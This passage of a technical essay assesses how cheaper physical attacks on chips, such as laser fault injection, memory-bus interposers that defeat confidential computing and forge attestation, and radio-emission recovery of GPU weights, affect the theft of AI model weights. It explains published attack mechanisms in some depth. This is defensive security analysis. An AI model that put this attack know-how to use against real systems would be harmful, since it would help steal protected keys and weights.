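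Two years later Sam Beaumont and Larry Trowell, of the security firm NetSPI, presented RayV Lite, a laser tool with open plans. WIRED's *A $500 Open-Source Tool Lets Anyone Hack Computer Chips With Lasers* put its price at $500. The tool was cheaper partly because of work at Royal Holloway, University of London, where researchers found, according to Tom's Hardware, that a weak laser acting for longer could be as effective as a powerful one acting briefly. Beaumont told WIRED, "We're not discovering anything new," and described the contribution as doing it at lower cost.

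NetSPI's *Pew Pew, Precisely* reports tests in which the tool flipped bits in control registers and made processors skip instructions. The targets were older microcontrollers made on a 180-nanometre process, and the team controlled the chip's clock so that the weak laser had time to act. NetSPI expects denser chips to require more power or better optics. The tool can also produce infrared images that show some activity inside a chip, but their resolution is lower than that of laboratory instruments and they are far from sufficient for reading a stored key.

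The Finnish firm Fraktal has also released plans for a laser fault injection rig that costs roughly the same as RayV Lite, according to *Fraktal Unveils a Low-Cost Open Source Raspberry Pi Pico-Powered Laser Fault Injection*. Fraktal compares it with laboratory equipment worth hundreds of thousands of euros, but that equipment can aim more precisely and works on more kinds of chip.

### A contest on one microcontroller

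Raspberry Pi's RP2350 is a better test of what cheap lasers can do, because the company deliberately hardened it against attack. The RP2350, released in August 2024, is a microcontroller, a small computer on one chip for use inside other devices. It has secure boot, which should let it run only software its owner has signed, and detectors that halt it if the supply voltage is disturbed. Raspberry Pi offered $10,000 to the first person to retrieve a secret from the chip's permanent memory.

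Nobody won the prize in the first month. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* reports that the company extended the deadline to the end of the year, doubled the prize, and received four valid entries. The company was impressed enough to pay all four in full.

One came from the engineer Kévin Courdesses, who describes it in *Laser Fault Injection on a Budget* (courk, 2025). He built a laser platform and used it to inject a single well-timed fault, which made the RP2350 check the signature on one piece of software and then run another. The voltage detectors didn't react because the laser disturbed only a small area of the chip. Raspberry Pi writes that Courdesses made several technical compromises to stay within his budget. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) cites the platform as an example of laser systems that now cost under €1,000.

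Raspberry Pi says that the contest led it to lower its estimate of "the cost and complexity of laser fault injection". This is better evidence than a toolmaker's advertisement, since the company had every reason to believe that its defences were expensive to beat and paid to find out otherwise. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), the contestants' joint paper, describes five attacks on the chip. The accompanying slides by Muench and colleagues list the cost of laser fault injection among the lessons learned.

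The contest also showed that equipment can be a small part of an attack's cost. Marius Muench, who broke in using a voltage disturbance instead of a laser, called the challenge a multi-month project with many dead ends. Several months of a skilled engineer's time would normally cost tens of thousands of dollars, which is more than the prize and far more than a home-built laser, so entrants evidently didn't charge commercial rates for their time. A criminal group that has to pay its specialists would need to cover that labor as well as the equipment.

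Two of the winning attacks disturbed the power supply, which is cheaper than using a laser. ENISA puts workstations for electrical disturbance in its lowest price band. Cheap fault injection existed long before cheap lasers, but the laser's added precision gave attackers a way to bypass detectors that monitor the supply voltage.

Raspberry Pi fixed the flaws behind four of the five attacks in later revisions of the chip, according to the slides by Muench and colleagues. The slides list no fix for the fifth, which reads the permanent memory directly with a focused ion beam, a laboratory instrument for imaging and altering chips. Ledger Donjon's *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug*, published on 18 September 2026, reports a successful attack on one of those revisions, known as A4. The team located the circuit that controls debugging access with a microscope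 that detects the faint light from switching transistors. They then used laser pulses to restore this access, which the chip's settings were meant to disable permanently, and recovered a secret from the permanent memory. The chip's voltage detectors, at their most sensitive setting, did not stop the attack. It required physical access, destructive preparation of the chip, and about $250,000 of laboratory equipment.

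The fixes may well have raised the cost of an attack, since they closed the cheaper routes then known. But the difference between about €1,000 and $250,000 doesn't measure their effect. The $250,000 is the price of the equipment this team used, not the lowest possible cost of the attack, and the two teams had different budgets and attacked different weaknesses.

### Which prices can be compared

| Work | Equipment | Task | Target | Result |
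|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key recovery of 2018 | $500,000 to $1 million | Readout | 20-nanometre FPGA | 256-bit key |
| Krachenfels and colleagues, 2020 | Under $110,000 | Readout | Same model of FPGA | 256-bit key |
| RayV Lite, 2024 | About $500 | Fault injection | 180-nanometre microcontrollers | Flipped bits, skipped instructions |
| courk, 2025 | Under €1,000 | Fault injection | RP2350, original version | Unsigned software runs |
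| Ledger Donjon, 2026 | About $250,000 | Light detection, then fault injection | RP2350, revision A4 | Stored secret |

The equipment column covers two different kinds of attack, so the drop from $1 million to $500 in six years is not a fall in the price of a single attack. The first two rows are about reading a key directly out of memory, and the third is about causing errors (fault injection). Fault injection reveals a secret only if the chip has a weakness that an error can expose, and the attacker has to find this weakness separately for each design. Among these results, the lowest price for reading a complete key optically is still about $110,000.

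Within fault injection, RayV Lite is best compared with a commercial station such as the one that Krachenfels and colleagues adapted, which cost about $102,000 with its laser, or about 200 times as much. Some of the saving comes from the lower precision that NetSPI accepted, so the price of equal performance must have fallen by a smaller factor. It is hard to tell how much smaller, because nobody has tried both machines on the same range of chips.

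None of the targets is a server processor. The RP2350 sits on a board that sells for about $5, and anyone can buy a few dozen to practise on. Attacking an accelerator could cost much more than attacking the RP2350.

### Whom the cheaper tools add

The research organization RAND developed the most widely used scheme for sorting attackers who might steal model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) defines five operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money an attacker has for one operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same levels to the theft of research ideas.

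| Level | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state agencies, standard operations | A hundred people, one year | Up to $10 million |
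| OC5 | The top state agencies, highest-priority operations | A thousand people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

Cheaper fault injection equipment helps amateurs only where someone else has already found an attack on the exact chip they are attacking and published it in enough detail to follow. Attackers below OC3 cannot afford a commercial laser station, while $500 of parts fits an OC1 budget. But at OC1 and OC2, time is a tighter limit than money. An OC1 attacker is an amateur with several days, and the people who broke the RP2350 took much longer and had more skill than the OC1 definition allows.

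Optical readout equipment already fit within the largest OC3 budget, but a microscope at full price would use between half and all of it, leaving little for wages or for getting at the target. A $110,000 station takes about a tenth, so a crime syndicate or an industrial spy could own one and still afford the rest of the operation. They could already rent equipment, as noted above, but owning it gives them privacy and unlimited use.

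OC3 also includes insiders. A disgruntled technician may be able to reach an accelerator but probably has neither a laser laboratory nor the skill to use one. A syndicate can pay for a laboratory but can't easily get into the building. Cheaper equipment makes cooperation between the two somewhat more plausible, but they would still have to remove hardware without anyone noticing, which is the hardest part.

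The known newcomers so far are mostly researchers, such as an independent engineer and small security firms. They publish attacks, which lowers the cost of finding them for others, but they also report flaws that makers can then repair, as Raspberry Pi did with most of those found in the RP2350. Criminals with the same tools would have no reason to publish, so the lack of known criminal cases is weak evidence that they aren't using them.

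A cheaper physical attack also matters only if it is a better option than other ways to steal the weights. RAND lists 38 ways, and breaking a chip's physical protection is one of them. Others include bribery, stolen passwords and a $180 USB cable that gives an outsider full remote control of a device. A thief with $200,000 to spend would probably try several of these before buying a laser. For most attackers, then, the price of laboratory equipment starts to matter only after the weights' owner has blocked the easier methods. Researchers have built bus interposers to attack server memory for under $1,000 each, much less than optical readout costs.

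### The objection that states could always pay

Many of the attackers that AI developers fear most are states, which could afford a million-dollar microscope long before 2020. One argument is that falling equipment prices change nothing important, because the dangerous attackers already had the equipment.

RAND's analysis supports much of this. An OC4 operation has up to $10 million, so even the most expensive microscope takes at most a tenth of the budget. RAND also argues that a state's real cost is lower than list prices. States build capabilities once and use them repeatedly, so each further operation costs far less than the first. In the formula above, they have already paid *F* and pay only *r*. For these attackers, the fall from $1 million to $110,000 hardly matters.

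The objection is weaker for attackers other than states, because many OC3 attackers have a motive to steal valuable weights but lack a state's laboratories. It also depends on states having unlimited attention. RAND describes OC4 operations as ones that the top cyber-capable nations can carry out more than 100 times a year, which isn't enough for every target, and the largest operations are much rarer. A desk-sized station could make it worthwhile to attack targets that wouldn't have justified time on a scarce machine. This is a guess about how agencies set priorities, and no public evidence confirms it.

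Cheap tools also make it harder to restrict who can get attack equipment. ENISA notes that makers of sophisticated chip tools generally know where such equipment can be bought and control most of the second-hand market. A buyer without a plausible reason might therefore have trouble getting a failure-analysis microscope, even if they could afford one. Nobody can monitor purchases of ordinary optical parts in the same way. This helps smaller states and private groups more than large intelligence agencies, which can easily buy through a respectable front.

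Confident claims about what states can or can't do deserve some suspicion. The experts RAND consulted agreed much more about attackers in OC1 to OC3 than about those in OC4 and OC5, and their answers about physical access varied widely. RAND adds that most state operations never become public, so estimates of states' abilities based on known cases are probably too low.

A developer that planned to resist OC4 should already have assumed an attacker with a good laboratory, so the lower prices give it little reason to change its plans. A developer that planned only for OC3 has more to reconsider, because RAND's benchmark defences don't include confidential computing until the level meant to stop OC4. It could meet the OC3 benchmark in full and still leave its weights unencrypted in the server's memory.

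## Cheap attacks on server memory and on attestation

A server's processor keeps most of its working data in separate memory modules, and a bus interposer can record the traffic between the processor and the memory. Confidential computing is supposed to make such recordings useless by encrypting everything that leaves the processor. In September and October 2025, university researchers published three attacks that got past this encryption on Intel and AMD servers: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. The equipment cost under €50 for one attack and under $1,000 for each of the others.

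All three target CPUs, but they matter for accelerators because NVIDIA's confidential computing depends on the GPU's host CPU. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs need a CPU that supports Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV, which isolate virtual machines.

### Why these attacks cost so little

Unlike modern transistors, the contacts in a memory socket are visible to the naked eye, and their layout follows a published standard so that modules from different makers fit. The signals are harder to record because they change billions of times a second, and this was thought to require expensive laboratory instruments. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, cite an earlier figure of about $170,000 for such a setup, but built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment.

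That is a drop of at least 170 times, though some of it comes from correcting an old estimate rather than from falling prices. Chuang and colleagues call the earlier figure vastly overestimated, so the attack may have been affordable for years before anyone demonstrated it. The price of laser fault injection fell by a similar factor, but the $500 laser was tested on old microcontrollers, while the cheap interposer recovered keys from recent server processors. The interposer attack therefore shows the steepest published fall in cost for an attack on data-centre hardware.

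*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), a paper about AMD's server processors, notes that attacks on memory generally require weaker attacker capabilities than fault injection does. An attacker using an interposer doesn't have to expose any silicon and so is less likely to destroy the target machine.

### How encrypted memory leaks

The server processors in question use deterministic encryption, in which the ciphertext depends only on the key, the data and the address where the data is stored. Intel uses a standard method called AES-XTS, which handles memory in blocks of 16 bytes. For a block *P* at address *a*, the ciphertext is

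*C* = *E*(*P* ⊕ *T*ₐ) ⊕ *T*ₐ.

Here *E* is encryption under the secret key, ⊕ combines two strings of bits, and *T*ₐ is a mask that the processor derives from the address. The mask makes equal data encrypt to different ciphertext at different addresses. But nothing in the formula changes from one write to the next, so writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext.

An observer can't decrypt the block but can recognize when its ciphertext repeats. If a program uses one block to store either "yes" or "no", only two ciphertexts ever appear there. Once the observer works out which is which, perhaps from what the program does next, they can read every later answer. Intel (2026) acknowledges in a technical paper on its memory protections that a physical attacker who sees the ciphertext many times can build a dictionary for each block, and that the encryption protects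 confidentiality only against someone who sees the ciphertext once.

This can expose even a long, random cryptographic key. Software that signs with a key usually works through it a few bits at a time, and the data it fetches from memory depends on those bits. Four bits have only 16 possible values, few enough to build a dictionary. An observer who recognizes what the software fetched at each step can reassemble the key.

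### What integrity and freshness protection would add

Integrity protection detects changes to memory. The processor uses a secret key to compute a short check value for each 64-byte line of data, stores the value beside the line, and verifies it whenever it reads the line back. Some Intel processors offer this with a 28-bit value, so a random forgery would pass about once in 270 million attempts. The check also covers the address, so it catches data that someone has moved. Intel stores the value in space that would otherwise hold error-correcting codes, so customers who turn on integrity protection give up some reliability.

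This does not stop an observer who only listens, because listening does not alter the data. It also fails against replay, in which an attacker puts back an old copy of a line along with its old check value. The old pair still passes the check because it was valid when the processor wrote it.

Freshness protection deals with replay by giving each line a counter that increases with every write, so an old copy no longer matches. If the counter also enters the encryption, the same data produces a different ciphertext each time, and the dictionary becomes useless. Intel once sold a similar protection in the consumer version of SGX, its older technology for isolating part of a program. That version varied the encryption on every write, and Sakurai (2026) writes in *TEE Anchor* that it resisted this class of attack.

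Intel gave up that design on servers to protect more memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, the amount protected rose from 512 megabytes to one terabyte. The old design was hard to scale because of its counters. With an 8-byte counter for each 64-byte line (an illustrative size), a terabyte of memory would need about 128 gigabytes of counters. That is far too much to keep on the processor, and counters kept in ordinary memory need protection of their own, which slows every access. Intel's current paper lists no protection against physical replay in either of its server modes, and only partial protection of confidentiality.

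### The three attacks

| Attack | Systems | Equipment | Result | Access besides the interposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, September 2025 | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | SGX attestation key | Control over the protected program's execution |
| Battering RAM, September 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Protected data | Software access to the redirected memory |
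| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Intel provisioning key; signing keys from an AMD virtual machine | Control of the operating system's kernel |

DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory, and SEV-SNP is the current version of AMD's SEV.

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed the WireTap attack. It used a passive interposer, which records traffic without altering it, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. From the recordings, the team recovered the key that a server uses to sign SGX attestation reports. The extraction took under 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual. The team then used the key to forge a report and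 join the test network of Secret, a blockchain that relies on SGX for privacy. The network sent them the secret seed that protects its data.

Battering RAM is an active attack. Its interposer behaves normally while the server starts, so it passes the checks that Intel and AMD added after an earlier attack by the same team. Later it redirects protected addresses to locations that the attacker controls, which lets the attacker corrupt encrypted memory or replay old contents (The Hacker News, 2025). KU Leuven, which did the work with the University of Birmingham, says that the attacker needs only limited access to the motherboard, which maintenance staff, for example, might have.

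Intel had said that WireTap and Battering RAM were specific to one generation of its Xeon processors with DDR4 memory. About four weeks later, in TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues observed DDR5 traffic on newer servers with fifth-generation Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 as affected.

The team extracted the provisioning certification key from the Intel server, which was fully updated and rated as trustworthy by Intel's own checks. Intel certifies this key, which in turn certifies the keys that sign attestation reports, so anyone who holds it can create their own signing keys. The team could then sign reports for any software on any computer. One such report contained nonsensical measurements and still verified at the highest trust level.

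AMD's Zen 5 processors can hide a virtual machine's encrypted memory from the host's software, a feature AMD introduced to stop earlier attacks of this kind, but a device on the memory bus can still read the encrypted data. The team recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, running inside a protected virtual machine. This result is narrower than the one on Intel because the keys belonged to the software, not to AMD's attestation system.

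Chuang and colleagues also took a private key from Secret's protected program, without using Intel's keys. They used it to get the master key that every validator on the network shares, so one server was enough to expose the whole network's data. Repairing Intel's attestation alone would not have prevented this.

### What the low price leaves out

TEE.fail requires control of the kernel, the core of the operating system. The setup recorded only one of the server's memory channels, and the team needed the kernel to make the secret cross that channel at a predictable moment. A company that owns the server already controls the kernel, and confidential computing is supposed to protect customers from that company. A technician who can open the case but can't log in would need help from someone else or a separate software attack.

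Reports differ on how long TEE.fail takes. The forum post gives about 15 minutes, while Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, gives three minutes. They may be counting different parts of the work, but both figures are for repeating a finished attack. Developing it was a research project by people who had already built WireTap. They had to work out how Intel's processors spread data across their memory modules and how to time the recording.

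Chuang and colleagues say that hobbyists could carry out the attack for the same money. Their claim is convincing for the hardware, but the rest is a forecast that would hold only if someone circulated the software in a usable form.

Attackers can also obtain an attestation key without an interposer. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* reports using software alone to extract the root secret behind AMD's attestation keys on an older generation, EPYC Milan. Protecting only the memory bus would not prevent this attack.

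### What a stolen CPU key means for a GPU

A customer using a confidential GPU server relies on two signed reports, one from the CPU about the virtual machine and one from the GPU about itself. NVIDIA's report was not tied to the particular virtual machine using the GPU. This seemed harmless as long as the CPU's report was reliable, because that report showed that the software inside the virtual machine was genuine, and that software collected the GPU's report.

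An attacker with a stolen Intel key can forge the CPU's report, and then nothing ties the GPU's report to the same computer. Chuang and colleagues showed that they could present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as if it were their own. They tested this on two applications built with dstack, a toolkit from the company Phala for running software in TDX virtual machines. One hosted programming notebooks and the other was a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection. A customer who checked every signature would have wrongly concluded that the workload was protected.

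The keys obtained this way were Intel's. SecurityWeek reported that they can compromise NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing, which accurately describes what the customer loses. However, the team did not extract a signing key from a GPU, and the borrowed GPU report was genuine. They also did not read weights out of GPU memory, and nobody else has done so by this method.

An attacker might not need to read the GPU's memory to get the weights. A key server that accepted a forged attestation report would send the weight-decryption key to the attacker's machine, and the attacker could then decrypt the stored weights. No one has demonstrated this with a commercial model, but each step follows from what Chuang and colleagues showed. Only which reports the key server accepts depends on the model's owner.

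Reading a chip's memory requires access to the chip that holds the secret. Guards around the owner's machines don't prevent forged attestation reports, however, because an attacker can buy a server of the right model, extract its key at home and use that key elsewhere. A key server that trusts every genuine Intel processor is therefore only as secure as the least protected of them. The owner can avoid this by having the key server trust only a list of the owner's processors. This is harder with rented machines, since the owner of the weights may not know which processors belong on the list.

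### What has changed since

The memory encryption on existing processors has not changed. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot alter the encryption engine with an update. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations, since it, like Intel, treats physical attacks as out of scope. Sakurai thinks waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic as of 2026.

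Intel suggests a partial remedy in software. Programs can mix random values into sensitive data before writing it, which makes repeats rarer. The random values take up extra memory and have to change on every write, because adding them once only makes the dictionary larger. Programmers would also have to know which of their data is sensitive in this way.

Most of the effort has gone into proving where a processor is. In June 2025, before any of the three attacks, Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies*, had pointed out that attestation gives a customer no information about who operates the machine, so the customer can't judge the risk of a physical attack. Several schemes now try to supply it:

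- Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let a server's owner sign a certificate for that machine's unique identifier. The forum post described the tooling as unreleased, but by September 2026 Sakurai reports that Intel ships it with its attestation software. It covers only Intel's processors.
- Proof of Cloud, an alliance of blockchain companies and others, keeps a register of processors and their locations. According to the forum post, only its first level is in operation, in which people go and check the hardware in person.
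- Sakurai's TEE Anchor applies the idea of owner-signed certificates to Intel, AMD and Arm processors. It is a prototype and adds about 5 milliseconds to a check on Intel's processors.

These schemes work even against a report forged with a stolen key, because the processor maker's certificate ties the key to the chip it came from, and that chip isn't on the trusted organization's list. They fail if the attacker gets access to a listed machine, a case Sakurai leaves outside the threat model.

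According to the forum post, Microsoft's Azure already signs a statement that a virtual machine is running on its premises. Google had no equivalent for ordinary TDX or SEV-SNP machines but was reportedly working on one. According to the same post, every blockchain network that responded publicly to the attacks either already restricted who could join or began to do so.

Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA are working on the gap between the two reports. A draft standard by Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026), *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, defines a combined result for a virtual machine and its GPUs on Azure. The customer is supposed to release secrets only if a verifier has established that all the parts are bound together. An optional field records whether this binding is proven, and "unknown" is a permitted value. Binding the parts goes further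 than delivering two reports together. Intel's own attestation service, for example, collects separate evidence from the virtual machine and the GPU and passes the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA for checking.

Binding would stop an operator from using another computer's GPU report. It would not prevent the operator from forging a CPU report, and the weight-decryption key goes to the virtual machine on the CPU, so the owner would still need some assurance about where that CPU is. The July 2026 draft also assumes that GPUs don't share confidential data over links such as NVLink. A model too large for one accelerator normally depends on those links, so the draft's basic scenario doesn't yet fit the models with the most valuable weights.

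## Whether these results carry over to AI accelerators

The laser attacks read keys from FPGAs and microcontrollers, and the cheap interposers recorded the memory traffic of server CPUs. None of these attacks took data from an AI accelerator. TEE.fail defeated the attestation of confidential GPU servers with a key taken from the CPU. Whether accelerators are exposed depends on how they differ from the chips researchers have attacked, and on what an attacker would find inside them.

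### How accelerators differ from the chips attacked so far

To read a bit optically, an attacker has to tell apart the transistors inside a single memory cell. A lens can separate two points only if they are at least

*R* = 0.61 *λ* / NA

apart, where *λ* is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (2020), a paper on chips that work only with a secret key loaded, applies this formula to laser probing. With an NA of about 3 and the two usual laser wavelengths, 1.064 and 1.34 micrometres, the limit is 0.22 to 0.27 micrometres, which the paper rounds to 0.2.

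Memory cells on current accelerators are smaller than that. TSMC makes NVIDIA's H100 data-centre GPU on a process from its 5-nanometre family. According to TSMC, the densest SRAM cell on its 5-nanometre process has an area of 0.021 square micrometres, equal to that of a square about 0.145 micrometres wide.

| Memory cell or limit | Area in square micrometres | Multiple of the 5-nanometre cell |
|---|---|---|
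| Register of the 60-nanometre FPGA | 63 | 3,000 |
| Battery-backed key memory of the 20-nanometre FPGA | 8.7 | 410 |
| SRAM of the 180-nanometre microcontroller | 4.8 | 230 |
| Smallest cell that Lohrke and colleagues expected the best lens to read | Just under 0.25 | 12 |
| Square as wide as the finest resolvable distance | 0.04 | 2 |
| Densest SRAM cell on TSMC's 5-nanometre process | 0.021 | 1 |

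About two whole cells fit into the smallest square that the optics can resolve. *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* reports a similar limit for logic circuits, where single gates become very hard to see at 7 nanometres and below. Photon emission analysis does no better, because the light from newer transistors peaks at about 1.8 micrometres and longer wavelengths give blurrier images. These limits are good evidence that published optical methods can't read an accelerator's ordinary SRAM, but weaker evidence that they can't read its keys, because makers don't publish the sizes of the registers that hold them.

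Accelerators are also large chips. The H100's silicon measures 814 square millimetres, about 20,000 times the area of the microcontroller memory that took 13 minutes to image. Searching the whole H100 for a key whose location is unknown would therefore take far longer than any search published so far.

Heat is an obstacle to anyone who needs to keep a large GPU running during a physical attack. A data-centre GPU can draw 700 watts and sits under a heavy heatsink or a liquid-cooled plate. In *Kraken*, a study of radiation from GPUs, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) warn that removing the heatsink from even a consumer graphics card can easily damage it, and that the card may overheat and shut down even with suitable cooling equipment. The GPU they measured at close range, in NVIDIA's small Jetson Orin Nano computer, has no heat spreader covering the silicon.

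A GPU that is off needs no cooling, but its SRAM and HBM lose their contents without power. Lee and colleagues describe two exceptions for SRAM: researchers preserved data by exploiting the memory's separate power supply, and a secret left an imprint in the cells that stored it. Both results come from general-purpose processors, and nobody had repeated them on an accelerator when Lee and colleagues wrote. In the 2018 FPGA attack, the key was readable with the main power off only because a battery powered the memory that held it. NVIDIA's GPUs store their permanent identity key in fuses and lose their session keys at reset.

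Finally, HBM sits inside the processor's package, so there is no socket in which to place an interposer. Lee and colleagues write that this rules out snooping on the memory bus, and that some GPU security designs therefore treat HBM as being as trustworthy as the processor chip. The lack of a socket makes this reasonable against a €50 interposer, but it doesn't show whether the memory would be secure if someone opened the package.

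The result can be much worse for a model's owner when the model is stored in ordinary memory. Lee and colleagues describe an attack on a model run by a commercial accelerator for small devices. The accelerator kept the model in the host processor's RAM. The attackers chilled the RAM so that it held its data for longer, then read the data out and corrected the errors. This gave them the whole model in working form without attacking the accelerator chip.

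### A terabyte of weights and a 32-byte key

Suppose a model has a trillion parameters at one byte each, which makes a terabyte. An accelerator with 50 megabytes of on-chip SRAM, the size of the H100's largest cache, can hold at most

50 million / 1 trillion = 0.005 per cent

of the model at any moment. The real share is lower, because the SRAM also has to hold intermediate results. An attacker who somehow captured all of it at one instant would have one twenty-thousandth of the weights. Reading it at the pace of the microcontroller experiment would take more than 14 months, even if the cells were as large and easy to read as the microcontroller's.

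A GPU with 288 gigabytes of HBM can hold 29 per cent of the model, so an attacker would need the contents of at least four GPUs.

If a 32-byte key decrypts the stored weights, it is worth more to a thief than everything in the SRAM. But the thief also needs a copy of the encrypted weights. Because the file is encrypted, its owner can keep it on ordinary storage and send it over ordinary networks, where an outsider may be able to copy it. If the owner guards the encrypted file closely as well, the thief needs a second break-in to get it.

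| What the attacker reads | Size | What else they need | What they gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of one accelerator's SRAM | 50 megabytes | Nothing | At most 0.005 per cent of the weights |
| Weight-decryption key | 32 bytes | The encrypted weights | All the weights |
| Session keys for the PCIe link | Tens of bytes each | A recording of that session's traffic | Whatever crossed the link while they were recording |
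| Attestation signing key | Tens of bytes | A key server that accepts the forged report, and the encrypted weights | The weight-decryption key, and with it all the weights |

Some of these secrets are not on the accelerator. In the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the secret that leads most directly to the weights is their decryption key, which goes to the host server's CPU. The GPU holds session keys and the keys that prove its identity. A GPU's signing key shows only that a GPU is genuine, and a careful key server also requires a valid report from the CPU before it releases anything.

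The small size of a key also helps the defender. *BARE-AI* (2026) makes a similar argument about attacks that flip bits in a model's weights. The weights are so large that they have to be stored in external memory, but the circuit that detects tampering needs only a few kilobytes and fits on the chip, where it is cheap to harden. Likewise, a chip maker can afford protections for a 32-byte key that would be far too expensive for a terabyte of data, so the key may be the best-defended target on the chip as well as the most attractive.

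A thief has less to steal when part of the model is already public. *Kraken* gives the example of a company that adapts a public model with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Anyone can download the original, so only the additional weights are secret. This makes theft by slow methods more plausible against companies that customize open models. It doesn't help a thief who wants a frontier model, because its developer keeps all the weights secret.

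The 0.005 per cent figure applies only to designs with separate memory. Some accelerators keep all the weights in SRAM instead. Groq's first inference chip has 230 megabytes of SRAM and no external memory, so a terabyte of weights would need more than 4,300 chips, each holding only about 0.02 per cent of the model. Cerebras builds a processor from a whole wafer of silicon, with 44 gigabytes of SRAM, so 23 wafers would be enough and each could hold more than 4 per cent of the model.

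### Weights recovered from GPU radiation

Researchers have recovered some weights from real GPUs by recording their radio-frequency emissions rather than by using light. A working chip's emissions vary slightly with the data it handles, so someone who records enough of them can work out individual weights without reading the memory.

The method exploits the way a chip adds up a long sum. A neural network multiplies each input *x* by a weight *w* and adds the products one after another, so the running total after step *j* is

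*s*ⱼ = *s*ⱼ₋₁ + *w*ⱼ*x*ⱼ.

When the new total overwrites the old one, some bits flip, and the radiation depends partly on how many flip. An attacker who knows the inputs and the previous total can calculate how many bits would flip for each possible value of *w*ⱼ. They do this for many inputs and keep the value whose predictions best match the recordings. Then they move on to the next weight.

*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) reported the first recovery of weights from GPUs by this method. The attack targeted two of NVIDIA's Jetson modules, small computers for products such as cameras and drones. Three years later, *Kraken*, by some of the same researchers, extended the work to a gaming card.

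| Chip | Model | Weights recovered | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Nano, 2023 | EfficientNet-B0, about 5.3 million parameters | 9,564 | 0.18 per cent |
| Jetson Orin Nano, 2023 | EfficientNet-B0 | 316 | 0.006 per cent |
| Jetson Orin Nano, 2026 | Small two-layer test network | 288 | The whole first layer |
| GeForce RTX 4090, 2026 | Llama 3.2 1B, about 1.2 billion parameters | 1 of the 3 attempted | About a billionth |

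The 2023 attack relied on conditions that favoured the attackers. They knew the model's architecture and inputs, had an identical device to practise on, and could open the target and place a probe close to the chip. Recording took ten days on the Jetson Nano and one day on the Orin Nano, and lining up the recordings took another day or two. Recovering each weight then took five or six minutes of computing.

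Extracting all of EfficientNet-B0's weights at six minutes each would take one computer about 60 years. The work divides easily among many machines, so *BarraCUDA* is probably right that a well-funded company or state could extract a model of this size from the older Jetson. The newer Orin Nano is harder to attack because, beyond the first layer, each running total depends on four weights at once. This raises the number of possibilities from 256 to about 4.3 billion, more than the team could compute. Extracting a trillion weights, even at the easy rate of five minutes each, would take one computer about 9.5 million years, or a million machines nearly a decade.

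Parallelism makes a GPU's signal harder to interpret, but it gave the Orin Nano only modest protection. Processing 16 inputs together instead of one multiplied the number of threads (parallel streams of calculation) by 14, but raised the number of recordings needed only from about 300,000 to 500,000. A small GPU can't run that many threads at once, so most of them wait their turn. The Jetson Nano has one streaming multiprocessor (NVIDIA's term for a processing block), the Orin Nano has eight, and an H100 has 132. *BarraCUDA* predicts that the cost of an attack will rise with the number of blocks, but it doesn't test a data-centre GPU.

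NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and recommended that users prevent physical access. This is hard for a company that sells cameras containing a Jetson, but easier for a data centre.

*BarraCUDA* attacked the GPU's general-purpose cores, whereas modern language models run mostly on tensor cores, circuits specialized for multiplying matrices. This was one reason to doubt that its result applied to large models. *Kraken* then recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small network running on the Orin Nano's tensor cores. It needed about 100,000 recordings on average and, in one example, just over 10,000. Better analysis therefore reduced the effort the attack required within three years. The attackers still had to choose the network's inputs, setting most of them to zero so that only one weight mattered at a time.

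*Kraken*'s experiment on the RTX 4090 is more striking but shows much less. The team placed an antenna up to a metre from the card, with a pane of glass in between, and recorded the card's electromagnetic radiation while it ran Llama 3.2 1B, a small open language model from Meta. From the recordings, they could tell how many words or word fragments the model had generated. They also tried to identify three weights, assuming for each that they already knew the seven weights before it. In an analysis of two million recordings, the correct value ranked first among 5,106 candidates for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for the third.

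This is convincing evidence that information about weights escapes from a large, fast GPU, but it falls far short of theft. The team says the signal is not yet practical to exploit. They estimate that without the seven known neighbours, each weight could require up to 2⁴⁴ guesses, about 18 trillion. That estimate assumes that the attacker can hold part of the calculation constant. In a language model the attacker can't do this simply by choosing the input, because the model first converts each word into a fixed list of numbers. The team adds that metal shielding would keep the signal from being picked up at a distance.

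### Encrypted accelerators and imperfect copies

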